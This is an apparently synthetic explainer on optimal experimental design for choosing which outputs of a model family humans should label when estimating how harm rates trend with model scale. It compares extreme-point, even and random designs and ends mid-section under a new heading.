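# Choosing which model outputs humans should label when estimating a safety trend: extreme-point designs and random sampling

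## What does a safety trend measure, and what does each human label add?

Developers often release large language models in families, whose members share a design and differ mainly in size. A safety trend is the change in how often these models produce harmful outputs as they get larger. To estimate one, a safety team gives every model in a family the same prompts, has people judge some of the outputs harmful or harmless, and fits a line to the results. The models can write far more than the team can pay people to read, so the team must choose which outputs to label. Under optimal design, the branch of statistics that deals with where to take measurements, the best choice for a straight-line trend is to label only outputs from the smallest and largest models. Random sampling doesn't require the trend to be a straight line, but it needs more labels to estimate the slope with the same precision.

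### Harm rates and the line through them

A model's harm rate is the share of its outputs, on a stated set of prompts, that human labellers judge harmful. *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft benchmark of harms to disabled people, uses the term this way and equates it with what red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) call the attack success rate. The same model can have a low harm rate on everyday questions and a high one on questions written to provoke harmful outputs, so a trend only makes sense if every model is tested on the same prompts.

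*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) presents a framework for measuring how the effort of making models safe grows with model size, or scale. Within a model family, the framework allows scale to be measured by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), the computing power used for training, or a score on capability tests. Canale notes that parameter count alone is ambiguous because developers who use their computing power well increase the training data along with the parameters. Analysts usually take the logarithm of whichever measure they choose, so that going from 1 billion to 2 billion parameters counts as the same step as going from 10 billion to 20 billion.

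For a real case, take Google's Gemma-3 family. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety, security and privacy, reports unsafe rates of 6.2% at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. A regression summarises such numbers with a line:

$$\text{harm rate} = \text{intercept} + \text{slope} \times \log(\text{scale}) + \text{error}$$

The intercept is the harm rate on the fitted line where the logarithm of scale is zero. The slope is the change in that rate per unit of log scale, and it is the usual summary of a safety trend. The error is the difference between a measured rate and the line. It comes from chance in which outputs were labelled, the labellers' judgement, and peculiarities of individual models that are unrelated to their size.

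Least squares, the standard way to draw the line, finds the intercept and slope that minimize the sum of the squared vertical gaps between the measured rates and the line. For Gemma-3, with scale counted in doublings from 1 billion parameters, the intercept is 5.9% and the slope is 2.0 percentage points per doubling. The fit is loose, with the line 1.4 points above the measured rate for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points below the rate for the 12-billion-parameter model.

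If the team repeated the exercise with a fresh draw of outputs each time, it would get slightly different slopes. The variance of the estimate is the average squared distance of those slopes from their mean. Its square root, the standard error, is in percentage points and gives a rough idea of how far a single estimate is likely to be from that mean. To halve a standard error that comes from the draw of outputs, a team needs four times as many labels.

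An estimate can also be biased, meaning that its average over all those repetitions differs from the true value. More labels of the same sort do not reduce this bias. For example, a labeller who overlooks one kind of harm will still overlook it after labelling ten thousand outputs.

### What a label costs, and how far to trust it

Human labels vary widely in price. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compares human and AI labelling of hate speech in TikTok comments, which are short and take no special training to read. It puts 5,000 crowd labels at $416, or about 8 cents each. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) paid doctors $65 a session to rate how concerning a chatbot's replies were when an AI model played a user with a psychiatric vulnerability. The 31 sessions produced 488 ratings at a little over $4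 each, about fifty times the crowd price. A typical session covered 16 exchanges in 22 minutes. Labellers of AI agents worked at a similar pace in *Risky-Bench* (2026), spending about 45 hours on roughly 1,750 records of agents at work, or a minute and a half per record.

Many studies collect several opinions on the same output. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of culturally specific harms in six Asian countries, used three native raters for each output in its human-labelled sample, which tripled the number of judgements to collect. People also shouldn't have to read too much harmful text in a day; Kim and colleagues capped their sessions at 60 to 90 minutes.

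The obvious alternative to human labels is an automated judge, an AI model that labels outputs cheaply but makes errors. In the TikTok study, an AI label cost about a tenth of a cent. But the judge still has to be checked against human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) calculates how many human labels that check requires, and treats expert ratings as still the standard for safety assessment. It accepts AI ratings as a substitute mainly when the stakes are low and what is being rated is well defined, and few would say that harm meets those conditions.

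People also disagree about harm. In *DisaBench*, Kim and colleagues gave each of 525 outputs to two labellers, all of them with lived experience of disability, and the two disagreed on 143 outputs, or 27.2%. Some agreement on the rest would be expected by chance, because two people who each call most outputs harmless will agree most of the time even if they label at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. The average kappa in the study was 0.31. Other safety studies report somewhat better agreement. Clinicians who rated chatbot replies for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), whose labellers judged difficult prompts rather than model outputs, reports a kappa of 0.55. Its human labels matched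 those already in the source dataset for only 72% of the prompts.

Labeller strictness may affect a trend less than it affects the overall harm rate. In *DisaBench* the overall rate was 17.5% among the outputs on which both labellers agreed, and 23.6% once a fifth rater had settled the disputes. Yet the rates of the three models rose by almost the same amount, from 25.8% to 32.0% for Llama 4 Maverick, from 17.1% to 22.9% for Grok-3 and from 10.1% to 16.0% for Phi-4, so the gap between the most and the least harmful model hardly changed. A trend's slope depends on the gaps between models, so strictness that raises every model's rate by the same amount changes only the intercept. Strictness that varies with scale can distort the slope, for example if larger models phrase harmful answers more politely and labellers let more of them pass.

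### Current practice: IndicSafe

Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, show how safety researchers now ration human labels. They put 6,000 prompts, 500 in each of 12 South Asian languages, to ten models and collected 60,000 outputs. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as the automated judge and sorted every output into safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual people then labelled 3,000 outputs, a 5% stratified sample. (To stratify is to divide the outputs into groups and sample from each; here the sample was balanced over harm categories, languages and models.)

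The 3,000 human labels were used to check the judge, GPT-4o. Average kappa between the judge and humans was 0.64, or 0.67 if near misses, such as ambiguous against unsafe, count as partial agreement. Kappa between humans was 0.67, so GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Agreement ranged from 0.56 on deliberately tricky prompts to 0.71 on requests for harmful instructions, and from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi.

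A judge can have a high kappa and still be biased. When Pattnayak and Chowdhuri checked 400 outputs for errors, they found 33 unsafe outputs that the judge had labeled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labeled unsafe. These errors only partly cancel, so the judge's harm rate in that sample is about 4.5 percentage points too low. That is more than twice the change per doubling in the Gemma-3 line. The error would not distort the trend if it were the same for every model, but checking this requires human labels on several models.

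Without the judge, the 3,000 labels spread over ten models come to about 300 each. The judge called 18.7% of all outputs unsafe, and for a model with a harm rate near that figure, 300 labels give a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. Reducing this to 1.1 would take 1,200 labels. The early labels on any one model therefore reduce the uncertainty about its harm rate much more than the later ones do.

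*IndicSafe* cannot provide a safety trend in the sense used here, which requires models that are alike apart from scale. Its models come from seven companies, and several have undisclosed sizes. Their unsafe rates range from 1% to almost 50%, for reasons that surely include much besides scale.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Statisticians have a general version of the problem. The pool is the set of all outputs that a team could send for labelling. A covariate is a quantity that the team knows for every output in the pool before anyone labels it, such as the scale of the model that wrote it or an automated judge's score. Kong, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Subdata Selection for Measurement-Constrained Linear Regression under Model Misspecification*, study exactly this situation, in which covariates are free and responses are expensive. If the straight line is correct and the errors are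 independent with equal variance, the least-squares coefficients from a labelled subset have the variance

$$\sigma^2 (X^\top \Delta X)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ is a table with one row of covariates per output, $\Delta$ marks the rows that receive labels, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the error. A design is a rule for how many labels go to each covariate value. Because the formula doesn't depend on what the labels turn out to be, a team can compare two designs before spending anything on labels.

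The simplest of the four common ways to choose outputs for labeling is to draw them at random from the whole pool. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot in real use, clinicians reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from all user conversations, whether or not an automated judge had flagged them.

Another option is an even design, which gives every model the same number of labels. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used a nearly even design, in which two people labelled 200 outputs from three models on three benchmarks, or about 22 per model-benchmark pair. Random sampling also gives each model the same number of labels on average if every model contributed equally many outputs to the pool.

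An extreme-point design labels only the outputs with the largest and smallest covariate values. Kong and colleagues describe one such existing method, IBOSS, which picks extreme rows to estimate the coefficients as precisely as possible.

Finally, a team can select by judge score. Weilnhammer and colleagues chose 375 exchanges for their doctors this way, taking 31 to 47 from each of the ten levels of the judge's scale. Such a sample has a far larger share of alarming exchanges than the pool, so its raw average would be a biased estimate of the harm rate. To estimate the rate, a team has to weight the labels to undo the selection.

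Choosing outputs is simpler for a safety trend than in the general problem because scale is a property of the model, not of each output. If a 27-billion-parameter model has written 10,000 outputs, all 10,000 have the same covariate value, so the formula gives no reason to choose one over another. When scale is the only covariate, choosing outputs means deciding how many labels each model gets. The team should draw each model's outputs at random, because hand-picking them would introduce bias. Unlike scale, a judge's score varies from one output to the next, so it can distinguish between two outputs by the same model.

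### Seven models and 700 labels

A made-up example makes the designs easier to compare. A family has seven models, evenly spaced on a log scale of size (for example, each twice the size of the one before) and coded from −3 for the smallest to 3 for the largest. The true harm rate, which the team does not know, rises by 2 percentage points a step, from 2% to 14%. The team has a large pool of outputs from every model and a budget of 700 human labels.

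| Model code | True harm rate | Labels, even design | Labels, extreme-point design |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 2% | 100 | 350 |
| −2 | 4% | 100 | 0 |
| −1 | 6% | 100 | 0 |
| 0 | 8% | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 12% | 100 | 0 |
| 3 | 14% | 100 | 350 |

At the price Weilnhammer and colleagues paid their doctors, 700 labels would cost about $2,900, and at the TikTok price about $58. The example favors the extreme-point design because the true trend is a perfectly straight line. Having seven models is also optimistic, since most of the published comparisons that Canale surveyed cover two to five sizes within a family.

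### Three questions behind one trend

A team that wants to know "the trend" may be asking any of three questions, and the same labels are not equally useful for answering each one. The Gemma-3 figures show how much the answers can differ.

The slope across all the Gemma-3 models is 2.0 percentage points per doubling. This is an average, so it describes each part of the range only if the trend is close to straight. The measured rate climbed much faster than that between 4 and 12 billion parameters, and it fell after 12 billion.

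The largest model's harm rate is 14.5% and the smallest model's is 6.2%, a difference of 8.3 points, while the fitted line puts the difference at 9.7 points. Comparing the two rates directly requires no assumption about the shape of the trend. Labels on the models in between help estimate the difference only if we assume a shape.

Developers often most want to know how the next, larger model will behave, which is also the hardest thing to estimate from labels on existing models. Extending the Gemma-3 line by one doubling, to 54 billion parameters, gives 17.7%, but the last measured step, a fall from 15.6% to 14.5%, would suggest a lower figure. Canale cites reports of trends that reverse direction or form a U as a reason to distrust extrapolation from small models, and also gives a mathematical reason. If the total effort needed to keep a model safe is a sum over several risks, each growing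 as its own fixed power of model size, the fastest-growing risk may contribute little at small sizes and dominate at large ones. A curve fitted to the small models will then underestimate how steeply the total rises at larger sizes, however precisely the team has measured the small ones.

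## Why do extreme points give the most precise slope?

Suppose a team measures the harm rates of two models, and each measured rate may be off by up to 1 percentage point. If the models are one step apart in scale, the two errors together can shift the slope by up to 2 points per step. If the models are six steps apart, the same errors can shift it by at most a third of a point per step. This is why extreme-point designs give a more precise slope. The algebra also shows how many labels such a design saves, which is a modest number.

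### The variance of the slope

Let $x_i$ be the scale code of the model that wrote output $i$, and let $y_i$ be the label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. With $\bar{x}$ for the mean code over all $n$ labelled outputs, the least-squares slope is

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\sum (x_i - \bar{x})\, y_i}{S}, \qquad S = \sum (x_i - \bar{x})^2$$

The slope is therefore a weighted sum of the labels, each weighted in proportion to its model's distance from the mean scale. Under the even design in the running example, the mean code is 0, so the 100 labels on the middle model have zero weight. They help set the height of the line but do not affect its slope.

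The lecture notes *Statistical Inference* (2016) derive the variance of this sum in two lines, assuming that the errors are independent and all have the same variance $\sigma^2$. Multiplying a label by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent labels add up:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\beta}) = \sum \left(\frac{x_i - \bar{x}}{S}\right)^2 \sigma^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{S}$$

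The team can do little about $\sigma^2$, but it chooses $S$, and it wants $S$ to be as large as possible.

In the running example, every code lies between −3 and 3. The sum of squared distances is smallest when measured from the mean, so $S$ is at most $\sum x_i^2$, the sum of squared distances from 0, which is at most $9n$. To reach $9n$, every label has to be on one of the two end models and the mean code has to be 0, so half the labels must be at each end. For a general range from $a$ to $b$, the same argument gives a smallest possible slope variance of $4\sigma^2 / (n(b-a)^2)$, so doubling the range of scale reduces this variance as much as quadrupling the number of labels.

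The split doesn't have to be exactly even. If a share $p$ of the labels is at one end, $S$ is $36np(1-p)$, and a 60–40 split lowers it by only 4%. The assumption of a straight line matters far more. *Statistical Inference* calls the two-point design best only for someone who is certain that the relationship is linear, and adds that researchers almost never use it because they rarely have that certainty.

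### How many labels the extremes save

With 350 labels at each end, the mean squared distance from the centre is 9, and $S$ is 6,300. With 100 labels on each of the seven models, the squared distances are 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, which average 4, and $S$ is 2,800. The slope variance is therefore 2.25 times as large under the even design, which would take 2.25 times as many labels to reach the same precision.

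To express this in percentage points, we need a value for $\sigma^2$. A yes-or-no label on a model with harm rate $h$ has variance $h(1-h)$, so the noise differs from model to model. For now, we use the variance at the average rate of 8%, 0.0736, for every model. The slope's standard error is then 0.51 percentage points per step under the even design and 0.34 under the extreme-point design, against a true slope of 2. An even design would need 1,575 labels to match the precision of 700 at the ends, and 312 labels at the ends would give the same precision as 700 spread evenly. Using 388 fewer labels would save about $1,600 at the price of the doctors who rated chatbot replies. At the price of the TikTok crowd labels it would save about $32, and few teams would leave the five middle models unlabeled to save that amount.

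The saving depends on the number of models. For $k$ evenly spaced models, the squared distance of the ends from the centre is $(k-1)^2/4$, and the mean squared distance under an even design is $(k^2-1)/12$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\frac{3(k-1)}{k+1}$$

| Number of models | Labels an even design needs for each label at the ends |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 2.00 |
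| 7 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 2.45 |
| 20 | 2.71 |

The ratio never reaches 3, however many models the family has. With two models, the designs are identical. For the two to five sizes that Canale found in most published comparisons, labeling only the extremes saves at most half the labels. The ratio is 1.78 for the four Gemma-3 models, which are not quite evenly spaced in log scale.

### Other meanings of "most precise"

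A fitted line also has an intercept, and a team may care about it, or about some prediction that uses both coefficients. The information matrix covers all of these. For a straight line it is

$$M = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\begin{pmatrix} n & \sum x_i \\ \sum x_i & \sum x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse of the information matrix contains the variances of the estimated intercept and slope, and their covariance. A larger information matrix means more precise estimates, but there are several ways to measure a matrix's size. Statisticians have to choose one that reduces the matrix to a single number before they can rank designs.

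D-optimality, the most popular criterion, maximizes the determinant of $M$. The pairs of intercept and slope that fit the labels reasonably well form an ellipse, called the joint confidence region, which shrinks as the determinant grows. Here the determinant equals $nS/\sigma^4$. Since $n$ is fixed, the extreme-point design, which has the largest $S$, also has the largest determinant. Glemser and Schwabe (2023), in *D-Optimal Subsampling Design for Multiple Linear Regression on Massive Data*, show that with any number of covariates, the determinant for all the coefficients and the determinant for the slopes alone differ only by a constant factor, so a selection that is D-optimal for all the coefficients is also D-optimal for the slopes.

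*Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) defines A-optimality as minimizing the total variance of the coefficients, and c-optimality as minimizing the variance of one chosen combination of them. Minimizing the variance of the slope alone is a special case of c-optimality. The A-optimal design depends on how the models are numbered, because A-optimality adds the variance of a rate to the variance of a rate per step. In the running example, with codes from −3 to 3, the A-optimal design puts half the labels at each end. If the same models are numbered from 0 to 6, the intercept becomes the harm rate of the smallest model instead of the middle one, and the A-optimal design puts 601 of the 700 labels on the smallest model. Renumbering doesn't change which design is D-optimal, because it multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant.

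V-optimality minimizes the average variance of predictions over a chosen set of points. Mussmann (2026), in *The Approximation Ratio for the Risk of Myopic Bayesian Active Learning*, describes V-optimality and A-optimality as the two natural aims in choosing data. If the chosen points are the seven existing models, the V-optimal design again puts half the labels at each end. The best design is different for forecasting the next model, which would have code 4. On a straight line, that model's harm rate is seven-sixths of the largest model's rate minus one-sixth of the smallest model's rate. An error in the largest model's rate therefore affects the forecast seven times as much as an equal error in the smallest model's, so the best design takes seven labels from the largest model for every one from the smallest. *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (2019)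 solves the general problem of predicting at a single point outside the observed range.

Seven-eighths of 700 is 612.5. The theory works with shares of the labels, and *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, points out that only whole numbers of observations can go into an experiment, so somebody has to round. With hundreds of labels the rounding makes no practical difference. These are the standard errors for the three designs, in percentage points and with the same constant noise as before:

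| Design | Slope, per step | Fitted rate, smallest model | Fitted rate, largest model | Forecast for the next model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.51 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Half at each end | 0.34 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Seven-eighths at the largest | 0.52 | 2.9 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The best design for forecasting estimates the slope no better than the even design does, so a team can't choose which labels to buy until it decides whether it wants a slope or a forecast. The figures in the last column also depend on the line continuing past the largest model.

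Earlier knowledge also changes the best design. *A note on optimal designs for estimating the slope* (2020) finds that when the line must pass through the origin, every observation should go to the far end of the range. A team would be in nearly this position if it had already labelled its smallest model thoroughly enough to treat that harm rate as known. Every new label should then go to the largest model, which would give the slope a quarter of the variance it would have if the team split the same number of new labels evenly between the smallest and largest models.

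### The equivalence theorem

The proof that the two-point design is best worked because a straight line is simple. With more coefficients, the determinant is hard to maximize by inspection, so a test for whether a proposed design is optimal would help. Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz gave one in 1960.

Describe a design by the share $w_j$ of labels at each value $x_j$. Let $f(x)$ be the column of terms in the regression, which for a straight line is 1 and $x$. The information matrix per label, leaving out $\sigma^2$, is $M = \sum w_j f(x_j) f(x_j)^\top$. The variance function

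$$d(x) = f(x)^\top M^{-1} f(x)$$

is then the variance of the fitted line at $x$, in units of $\sigma^2/n$. According to the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, which *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) states in full, these three conditions are equivalent:

1. The design maximizes the determinant of $M$.
2. The design minimizes the largest value of $d(x)$ over the allowed range.
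3. The largest value of $d(x)$ equals the number of coefficients.

The third condition is the useful one because it restricts where a D-optimal design can place labels. The average of $d(x)$ over a design's own labels always equals the number of coefficients, so the largest value of $d(x)$ can never be smaller than that number. In a D-optimal design the largest value equals the average, so $d(x)$ must be at its maximum wherever the design places labels.

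For any design that is symmetric around 0, the variance function of a straight line is $1 + x^2/m$, where $m$ is the mean squared code. With half the labels at each end, $m$ is 9, and the function equals 2 at both ends and is lower everywhere between them. The theorem's limit is 2, the number of coefficients in a line, so this design passes. For the even design, $m$ is 4 and the function rises to 3.25 at the ends, so that design fails. The excess at the ends shows where more labels would help most. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recommends the theorem for checking designs this way, since checking one function replaces a comparison with every other possible design.

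*Optimal experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) explains that a D-optimal experiment also minimizes the largest prediction variance over the whole range. In the running example, a team that labels outputs from only the two end models therefore keeps the largest standard error among all seven estimated harm rates as small as possible, provided that the trend is a straight line. With this design, the standard error is largest at the two ends.

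### Several covariates and a fixed pool

If a team wants to separate the effect of scale from that of other covariates, such as prompt length or an automated judge's score, the regression has a slope for each covariate. Chasiotis and Karlis (2023), in *Subdata selection for big data regression*, show that the determinant of the information matrix is proportional to the generalized variance of the labelled covariates, a single number that measures their joint spread. This variance is largest when each covariate varies as much as possible and no two are correlated.

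If the team could generate outputs with any covariate values, it would choose the corners, where every covariate is at its minimum or maximum. Scale and prompt length give four corners: the smallest and largest models, each with the shortest and longest prompts. Wang, Yang and Stufken (2017) prove in *Information-Based Optimal Subdata Selection for Big Data Linear Regression* that no selection gives the information matrix a larger determinant than one that uses every corner equally often. But ten covariates have 1,024 corners and twenty have more than a million, and the team can't generate an output with a particular judge score. It has to choose from the outputs it has, and most of those are far from any corner.

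Choosing the best subset of a pool is a hard computing problem. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 outputs from only 100, which is too many to try, and a fast shortcut is unlikely. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Subdata Selection*, prove that D-optimal selection is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a vast class of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. An early proof, which *Many (most?) column subset selection criteria are NP hard* (2025) cites, converts the search for a round trip through every point of a network into D-optimal selection. For A-optimality, *Proportional Volume Sampling and Approximation Algorithms for A-Optimal Design* (2018) proves that even getting within some fixed factor of the best selection is NP-hard when the number of labels equals the number of coefficients. The problem is easy when scale is the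 only covariate, because the team only has to choose seven counts.

#### Relaxing the problem

In practice an approximate answer is good enough, and there are good ways to compute one. Wang, Yu and Singh (2017), in *On Computationally Tractable Selection of Experiments in Measurement-Constrained Regression Models*, consider problems like measuring wind speed on Minnesota's highways, where instruments can stand only at intersections and the budget covers a few of them. In the exact problem, each candidate gets a weight of 1 (measure it) or 0 (leave it out). Their relaxation minimizes the A-optimality criterion but allows any weight from 0 to 1, as long as the weights add up to no more than the number of measurements. The relaxed problem is convex, so an algorithm that keeps lowering the criterion ends up at the true minimum.

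The solution usually gives fractional weights to more candidates than the budget allows, and nobody can label three-tenths of an output. So there is a second step, which turns the weights into an actual selection. One version draws candidates at random with probabilities based on the weights. Another is greedy, making the best choice at each step without looking further ahead. For the greedy version, Wang, Yu and Singh prove that the squared error of the coefficients is at most

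$$1 + \frac{p(p+1)}{2(k-p+1)}$$

times the best achievable, for $p$ coefficients and $k$ labels. With 2 coefficients and 700 labels this is 1.004, so almost nothing is lost. With 51 coefficients and 1,000 labels it is 2.4, a much weaker promise, although a guarantee covers the worst pool and most pools are kinder.

A simpler greedy method skips the relaxation. It starts with no labels and keeps adding whichever output reduces the total variance most. Mussmann shows that its final variance is at most $h + 1.58$ times the optimum, where $h$ measures how much the single most informative output would add to what the team knew at the start. He also constructs small pools in which the method does badly. With $h$ at 1,000, its final variance is about 200 times the optimum. Looking at the labels as they come in would not help, because the variance in his linear model doesn't depend on them.

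No real selection can beat the relaxed optimum, so it is a useful benchmark even for a team that selects in some other way. Yang and colleagues use a version of it to grade methods by efficiency, the fraction of a method's labels that the best selection would need for the same precision. When they chose 1,000 rows from pools of 100,000 with ten correlated covariates, random sampling was 42% efficient under D-optimality and 28% efficient when graded on the total variance of only five of the slopes. Their own method, which builds on the relaxation, came within 0.01% of the bound under D-optimality and took well under a second on a laptop.

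#### Accepting or rejecting each output

Glemser and Schwabe get a much simpler rule by assuming that the distribution of the covariates is known. If the team can label a fixed share of the pool and the covariates have a bell-shaped or similarly symmetric distribution, the D-optimal selection is every point outside an ellipsoid centred on the mean. The share determines the size of the ellipsoid. With one covariate, the ellipsoid is an interval, and the team labels the two tails.

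A team can apply the rule to each output as it arrives, without comparing it with the rest of the pool. But the rule's gain over random sampling shrinks as the number of covariates grows. Glemser and Schwabe calculate that with 1,000 normally distributed covariates, random sampling is at least 89% efficient when the team labels 1% of the pool or more. In so many dimensions, nearly all points are about equally far from the centre, so choosing the farthest gains little.

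#### Leverage sampling

Leverage sampling is a compromise between picking extreme outputs and drawing at random. An output's leverage is the variance function from the equivalence theorem, computed for the whole pool and divided by the pool's size. It is high for outputs far from the centre. The team draws outputs at random with probabilities proportional to their leverage, so unusual outputs are selected more often, but ordinary ones can still be selected.

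In the running example, with equally many outputs from each model in the pool, leverage is proportional to $1 + x^2/4$. On average, 700 draws give 162.5 labels to each end model, 100 to each model one step in, 62.5 to each model two steps in, and 50 to the middle one. The mean squared distance from the middle is 5.5, compared with 4 for the even design and 9 for the extremes. An equally precise slope estimate therefore takes about 1.6 times as many labels as it would with all of them at the ends, but the team gets labels from every model.

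That result is respectable for one covariate, but leverage sampling has done less well elsewhere. In tests by Yang and colleagues, its efficiency was 42%, the same as random sampling to the nearest percent. Wang, Yu and Singh note that it can be worse than uniform sampling, depending on the pool.

### IBOSS

Wang, Yang and Stufken developed the extreme-point method IBOSS (information-based optimal subdata selection) for datasets too large to analyze in full with limited computing power. It selects a small part of the data for fitting a regression. Because the selection uses only the covariates, it works equally well when labels are scarce.

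With $p$ covariates and a budget of $k$ labels, set $r = k/(2p)$. The algorithm is:

1. For the first covariate, take the $r$ outputs with the smallest values and the $r$ outputs with the largest.
2. Remove those outputs from the pool.
3. Do the same for the second covariate with the outputs that remain, then for the third, and so on.
4. Label everything selected and fit the regression by ordinary least squares.

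With 700 labels and two covariates, say prompt length and judge score, $r$ is 175. The team would label the 175 outputs with the shortest prompts and the 175 with the longest, then the 175 lowest-scoring and 175 highest-scoring of the remaining outputs. If scale is the only covariate, $r$ is 350 and IBOSS is the same as the extreme-point design.

The algorithm ignores correlations between covariates and doesn't look for corners, so it is only roughly D-optimal. But it is fast, because it only has to find the extreme values of each covariate.

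#### What a larger pool adds

The main theorem about IBOSS concerns a fixed number of labels, $k$, and a growing pool. The covariates in a random sample are about as spread out as those in the pool, so drawing 1,000 outputs from a million gives a slope no more precise than drawing 1,000 from ten thousand. Wang, Yang and Stufken prove that under random sampling, the variance of the estimates cannot fall below a bound of order $1/k$, however large the pool is. The bound also holds for leverage sampling, as long as the covariates don't have extremely heavy tails.

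The variance of an IBOSS slope is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{p}{k \times \text{range}^2}$$

where the range is the distance from the smallest to the largest value of that covariate in the pool. If the covariate has no upper or lower limit, a larger pool contains more extreme values. The range keeps growing, and the slope's variance falls towards zero while the number of labels stays the same. How fast it falls depends on the tails. For a normal distribution, the variance eventually shrinks only in proportion to one over the logarithm of the pool size. For distributions with heavier tails it shrinks much faster.

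The intercept gets no such benefit, because its variance is at least $\sigma^2/k$ however large the pool is. Wang, Yang and Stufken propose computing the intercept from the average response over the full dataset, but a team short of labels can't do this because it requires labels for the whole pool. So even when IBOSS gives a very precise slope, the overall level of harm remains about as uncertain as one would expect from the number of labels.

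In their main simulation, they generated pools of between 5,000 and a million rows with 50 covariates, selected 1,000 rows by each method, and repeated this 1,000 times. With normally distributed covariates, the squared error of the IBOSS slopes was about 80% of that under random or leverage sampling. The gain is small because the 1,000 labels are split among 50 covariates. Each covariate gets ten rows at each end, and a row that is extreme in one covariate may be ordinary in the other 49. With a mixture of distributions that included heavy-tailed ones, the gain was much larger. A thousand rows that IBOSS picked from a million gave a better estimate than a full analysis of 100,000 rows, whose squared error was 2.4 times as large.

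The same paper includes a test of IBOSS on real data, a survey of what 1,827 people ate. Using 50 of them, IBOSS estimated the effect of carbohydrate intake on calories at 3.76, compared with 3.71 from the full data. It missed a weak effect of body mass index that was borderline significant in the full data. All of these results come from linear regressions that fit reasonably well, and results from later tests are more mixed.

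#### Why the gain does not carry over to model scale

The advantage of labeling the tails depends heavily on whether the covariate has limits. The table below applies the two-tails rule of Glemser and Schwabe to a single covariate and 1,000 labels. Each entry is the number of randomly drawn labels that would give as much information about the slope as one label from the tails.

| Pool size | Normal covariate (no limits) | Covariate spread evenly over a fixed range |
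|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4.39 | 2.71 |
| 100,000 | 8.45 | 2.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.70 | 3.00 |

The advantage keeps growing with the pool in the middle column, but in the right-hand column it soon levels off just below 3, the same ceiling that applies to a long row of evenly spaced models. Glemser and Schwabe remark that the gain is bounded whenever the covariate is bounded.

Model scale is a bounded covariate. A team can have each of its seven models write a million more outputs, but every output will still have one of the same seven codes. The largest possible $S$ for 700 labels is still 6,300, and the slope's standard error is still 0.34 points per step. An automated judge's score usually has a fixed top and bottom too. A covariate such as conversation length comes closer to what the theorem requires, but few teams label outputs to learn how harm varies with length.

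The team can widen the range of scale only by adding a model. A model twice the size of the largest would widen the range from six doublings to seven, and the team could then reach the same precision with 514 labels instead of 700. Saving 186 labels would not justify training a larger model. A model half the size of the smallest would widen the range equally at a tiny fraction of the cost, provided the same linear trend holds at that size.

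## What changes when labels are yes or no and harm is rare?

The standard errors so far use the same label variance for every model, but the variance of a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, which depends on the model's harm rate $p$. In the running example, the smallest model has a harm rate of 2% and a variance of 0.0196, while the largest has a harm rate of 14% and a variance of 0.1204, about six times as much.

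This correction hardly affects the comparison between the even and extreme-point designs. With the true variances, the slope's standard error is 0.50 percentage points per step under the even design (0.51 before) and 0.33 under the extreme-point design (0.34 before). However, unequal noise changes how a team should divide its labels between the two ends. The best division also depends on whether the team measures change in percentage points or in relative terms, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% is only 0.9 percentage points but a tenfold increase.

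### Logistic regression

A straight line in percentage points eventually leaves the range of possible harm rates. In the running example it reaches 0% one step below the smallest model and is negative after that. Logistic regression avoids this by fitting a straight line to the log-odds:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x$$

The odds are the number of harmful outputs per harmless one, so a harm rate of 2% means odds of 1 to 49. Each step up in scale adds $\beta_1$ to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. As the harm rate rises from 2% to 14%, the odds grow about eightfold. Over six steps, this gives a slope $\beta_1$ of 0.35, which means the odds grow 41% per step.

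A trend that is straight in probability is usually curved in log-odds, and vice versa. The logistic curve through 2% and 14% gives 5.4% for the middle model, whereas the true rate in the running example is 8%. The logistic calculations below use this curve for the whole trend.

Software usually fits the coefficients by maximum likelihood, which means finding the values that make the observed labels most probable. Atkinson and Woods (2015), in *Designs for Generalized Linear Models*, give the information matrix:

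$$M = \sum p_i(1-p_i)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & x_i \\ x_i & x_i^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

When labels are yes or no, a label's information about the log-odds of harm is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the harm rate, so the noisiest labels are the most informative. A small change of $\delta$ in the log-odds changes the harm rate by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. The label's information is the square of that sensitivity, $[p(1-p)]^2$, divided by the label's variance, $p(1-p)$, which leaves $p(1-p)$. This peaks at 0.25 when the harm rate is 50%. At a harm rate of 0.1% it is about 0.001, so a label there contains about 1/250 as much information.

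### The best points are no longer the extremes

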